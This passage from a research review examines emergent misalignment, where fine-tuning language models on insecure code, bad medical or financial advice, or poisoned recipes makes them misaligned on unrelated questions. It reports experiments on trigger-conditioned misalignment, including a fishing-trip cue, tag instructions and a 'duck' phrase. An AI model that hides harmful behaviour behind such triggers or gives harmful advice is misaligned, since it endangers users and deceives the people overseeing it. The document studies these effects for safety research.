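| Average | −.75 | −.08 | .43 |

Only the fine-tuned models consistently became less evil as prompts got further from the code data. The instructed models' average correlation of −.08 is misleading because it combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the correlation was as strong for the instructed model as for the fine-tuned one.

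The pattern's absence from most of the instructed models is also unsurprising, because distance is measured from insecure code, which they never trained on, and an instruction to be evil applies to every request. Fine-tuning provides evidence of bad character only in a particular kind of conversation, much as seeing a colleague only at work might leave someone unsure how that colleague behaves at home.

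The comparison refutes the idea that narrow training makes a model equally evil in every situation, but the model could still move along a single moral scale by different amounts in different situations. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers only when it has moved more than 5 units towards evil. Training on insecure code might move it 6 units on questions about software, 3 on questions about money and 1 on requests for a poem. The model would then give misaligned answers only to the software questions, even though it had moved in the same direction on all three.

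Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of change. Fine-tuning moved the activations for training prompts and for unrelated questions in similar directions. At the end of each prompt, the similarity was greater for questions whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. They didn't test whether these changes were moral. Researchers could test this by fixing a moral direction before training and measuring how far activations move along it for prompts at different distances from the training prompts. If there is a common scale, activations for distant prompts should move less along it, rather than in an unrelated direction.

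### Overlapping features

Researchers have proposed several other explanations of why narrow training has broad effects, not all of which exclude a moral scale. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations rest on different data, models and training methods, so the published results can't be used to choose between them.

One explanation for the spread is the way a model stores concepts. A model represents many more concepts than it has activations in a layer, so their directions can't all be at right angles. This overlap is called superposition. If harmful medical advice overlaps with other harmful concepts, strengthening it will also strengthen them. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) develop this account in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared training data with a harmful direction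 and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm.

Whether superposition competes with a moral axis as an explanation depends on why the features overlap. If cruelty and deceit overlap because writers often attribute both to the same characters, superposition describes how a moral axis works inside the model. But some features may overlap by chance, because the model fits many concepts into a small space. Training on insecure code could then make a model deceitful only because the directions for insecure code and deceit happened to be close.

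If several models learn from the same text but start pre-training with different random weights, overlaps due to the text should reappear in each model, while accidental ones should vary. Researchers could therefore pre-train such models and give them the same harmful fine-tuning. If the same faults spread in all of them, and people's ratings of which faults go together predict the order, the overlaps are probably not accidental.

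### When a broad lesson is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) proposes another explanation. A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming bad in general or only in medicine. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fits the training data better, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text.

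A simple example shows how training could favour the general solution. Suppose that a broad feature for bad advice has an activity of 3 on the training examples, while a narrow feature for bad medical advice has an activity of 1. If *b* and *n* are the strengths with which these features affect the answer, the total effect is

3*b* + *n*

Training changes each strength in proportion to the feature's activity, so *b* grows three times as fast as *n*. When the total effect reaches 1, *b* is .3 and *n* is .1, and the broad feature provides .9 of the effect. The broad feature is also active when users ask about money, so the model gives bad financial advice too.

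Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a mostly narrow solution by penalising certain features, but misalignment returned when they trained for much longer. These results suggest that narrow solutions exist but that ordinary training tends to miss or drift away from them.

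A moral axis could be the broad feature that makes the general solution easy. But this explanation works equally well for training with no moral content, such as the old bird names that led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. It also doesn't show that the broad feature is moral rather than evaluative.

A better test would compare a model trained to be cruel to both patients and investors with one trained to be cruel to patients but kind to investors, using the same amount of data. If a moral axis makes broad lessons easy to learn, the second rule should take longer to learn and be less stable. Repeating the comparison with careless and careful answers, all of them well-meant, would measure the effect of a general evaluative axis.

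Some of the broad effect may instead come from losing earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A moral axis gives no reason to expect misalignment from the upvoted answers, because helpful answers about chemistry are not evidence of bad character.

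### Characters that become harder to keep apart

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to maintain distinct characters. This is the most direct rival to the explanation that the model simply moves along a moral scale. They had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about moral values ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

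Answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers by the same character to the same question. It fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning on code, whether secure or insecure. None of the models lost a detectable amount of knowledge on a standard test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format, so the models had not just stopped following instructions.

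One result counts against the idea that these models had become ordinary villains. When the original models played a toxic character, they rated care and fairness low in importance. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly rated both highly, along with the other moral values. They may rate everything highly, but one wouldn't expect that from a villain either.

The evidence that characters become harder to distinguish is weaker. After training on insecure code, different characters' average answers were 70% further apart, although they should be closer together if the characters had become harder to distinguish. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as a loss of nuance, because the answers had moved to the extremes.

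They also looked at the activations of one Qwen model as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters were spread over, using the participation ratio:

PR = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Each *λ* is the variance along one direction. For example, four directions, each with a variance of 1, give a ratio of 4² / 4, or 4. In the model's last layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged across all layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

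The ratio can fall even if a model still makes all the same distinctions between characters. If the variance along one of the four directions doubles and the others stay the same, the ratio is 5² / 7, or about 3.57, which is 11% lower. This could happen if the moral axis became more important. The model would represent its characters more starkly as good or evil and still distinguish them in every other way. Finding out which direction gained variance, and whether the characters at its two ends differ in morality, would help test this explanation.

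Costa and Vicente propose a test that could distinguish their account from the explanation that the assistant's character changes. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering the questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant became misaligned while its other characters stayed distinct and consistent, misalignment would not require the collapse. If protecting the other characters also prevented the misalignment, that would support their account, though the extra training might just have made the harmful behavior harder to learn.

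### Misalignment behind a trigger

Misalignment can also be limited to particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when it was asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in response to certain cues.

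The safe recipes might have taught the model where to behave well. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed this contrast by training three models only on bad medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags. The percentages of misaligned answers to unrelated questions were:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
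|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When the training data lacked the instruction, the models' misalignment rates were between 9.5% and 23.5%. The trigger therefore limited where misalignment appeared but did little to weaken it there. It contained misalignment less completely for financial advice, where rates without the trigger ranged from 6.25% to 16.25%. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too common in general knowledge for the model to isolate them.

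Saxena also argues that the models respond to a trigger's meaning rather than its exact wording. Rephrasing the instruction about tags reduced Qwen's misalignment from 21.8% to about 10% or 11%, still far above the rate without the instruction. In another experiment, Qwen learned to give bad advice when told to begin with "it looks like a duck". It was misaligned 17.5% of the time with this phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". But every rephrasing kept either the words for the tags or the word "duck", so the models may have responded to those words. Replacing "duck" with a word such as "mallard" would test meaning better.

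Containment fits Li and colleagues' results on distance, since a familiar phrase should bring a prompt closer to the training data. Containment is harder to reconcile with a permanent change in the assistant's character, but a trigger could still move the model along a moral direction for one conversation. To test this, researchers could extract a moral direction from the original model and measure the fine-tuned model's position on it with and without the trigger. They could then block movement along that direction while the trigger is present. If the misaligned answers disappeared and the model kept its other abilities, the trigger would be working through the moral direction. If the answers stayed just as harmful, the model must have learned to produce them in some other way.
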